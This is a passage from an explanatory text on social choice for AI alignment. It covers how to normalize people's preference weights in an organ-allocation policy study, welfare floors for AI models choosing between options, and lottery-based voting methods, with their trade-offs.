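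| Transplant rate of biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate of socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles traveled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

Under the participants' average weights, the current policy achieved 66% of what a planner with perfect foresight could have achieved, and the trained policy achieved 95%. Survival on the waiting list had the second-largest weight, but it differed by only 0.3 percentage points among all the policies tested, so it barely affected the comparison.

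The participants stated how they would trade one measure against another, but nobody stated how one participant's weights should count against another's. Doubling all of a person's weights doesn't change that person's comparisons, so the weights must be normalized before averaging. Zilberstein and colleagues scale each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1 (a Euclidean length of 1). They note that the weights themselves could be made to add up to 1 instead.

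The choice of how to scale each person's weights can matter a good deal. Suppose one participant cares only about life-years and another cares equally about all six measures. If each person's weights are scaled to a Euclidean length of 1, the first puts a weight of 1 on life-years and the second puts 0.41 on each measure. Averaging these and rescaling the result to add up to 1 gives life-years a weight of 0.41. If each person's weights are instead scaled to add up to 1 before averaging, life-years get 0.58. The Euclidean method gives more influence to people who care about many things.

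These two options are closely related to range and variance normalization. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, so if every combination of measures were possible, a person's value would run from 0 to the sum of their weights, and making the weights add up to 1 would be range normalization. If the six measures varied independently and by the same amount, the standard deviation of a person's value would be proportional to the Euclidean length of their weights, so fixing that length would be variance normalization.

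The choice is easier to defend here than in a side-effect penalty, because the participants were giving opinions about how to treat patients, and equal lengths give them an equal say, much as in a vote. If Ana, Ben and Cara filled in the same survey about harm to themselves, equal lengths would mean assuming they all have the same amount at stake.

### Floors on welfare

A designer can also set a minimum welfare for each person instead of an exchange rate between people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for an AI model that repeatedly chooses between two options. Each option is described by a list of features, and each person's preferences by a weight on every feature. The model's impact is a single list of how far its choices shift each feature on average, compared with choosing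 at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these shifts, each multiplied by that person's weight on the feature.

Because welfare is a weighted sum, finding the impact with the highest total welfare is a standard optimization problem, and a floor under one person's welfare adds one linear constraint. They prove that the best model under such floors also maximizes a sum without floors that gives larger weights only to people who would otherwise fall below their floor. A floor therefore sets caring coefficients by stating the result they should achieve.

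They computed the effects with real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. The last set contained 2,387 people. Maximizing total welfare and reinforcement learning from human feedback both left some of these people worse off than a model that chose at random. With floors, nobody fell below the minimum, but average welfare dropped, and higher floors lowered it further. Most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people.

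Some welfare floors don't require a common unit. One such floor is the welfare a person would get from a model that chooses at random. Doubling all of that person's weights doubles their welfare but leaves this floor at zero, so the same models pass. The choice of unit also makes no difference if the floor allows each person to lose a fixed fraction of the most they could gain. It does matter if the floor is the highest level that everyone can reach at once, because finding that level requires comparing different people's numbers directly.

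The units still matter above the floors. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each person's preferences from choices, using a formula that gives larger weights to people who choose more consistently. Unless a designer rescales these weights before adding them up, consistent people have more influence on the total. In the kidney and food data, people's preferences differed mostly in size rather than direction, and differences in consistency would produce the same pattern.

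Floors also fail when the agent has to harm somebody. If each of the three delivery routes harms one person, a floor at the baseline forbids all of them. Allowing everyone to lose up to 15% of their range would rule out the route past Ben, who would lose 30%, and leave the routes past Ana and Cara. The agent would then need a common unit to choose between those two, or it would have to choose at random.

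Their paper also describes a family of voting methods that use only which option each person prefers in each decision, not how strongly they prefer it, so nobody can gain by exaggerating. In one of them, the designer picks a person at random for each decision and follows that person's preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can approximate the average result of such a lottery to any desired accuracy. But a weak preference of the majority can override a desperate need of a few. They prove that the resulting loss of welfare can be arbitrarily large, though it was limited in their four data sets.

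They concede that stated weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, but reply that reinforcement learning from human feedback already sets such weights through the choice of people who label the data, and that those weights are not disclosed.
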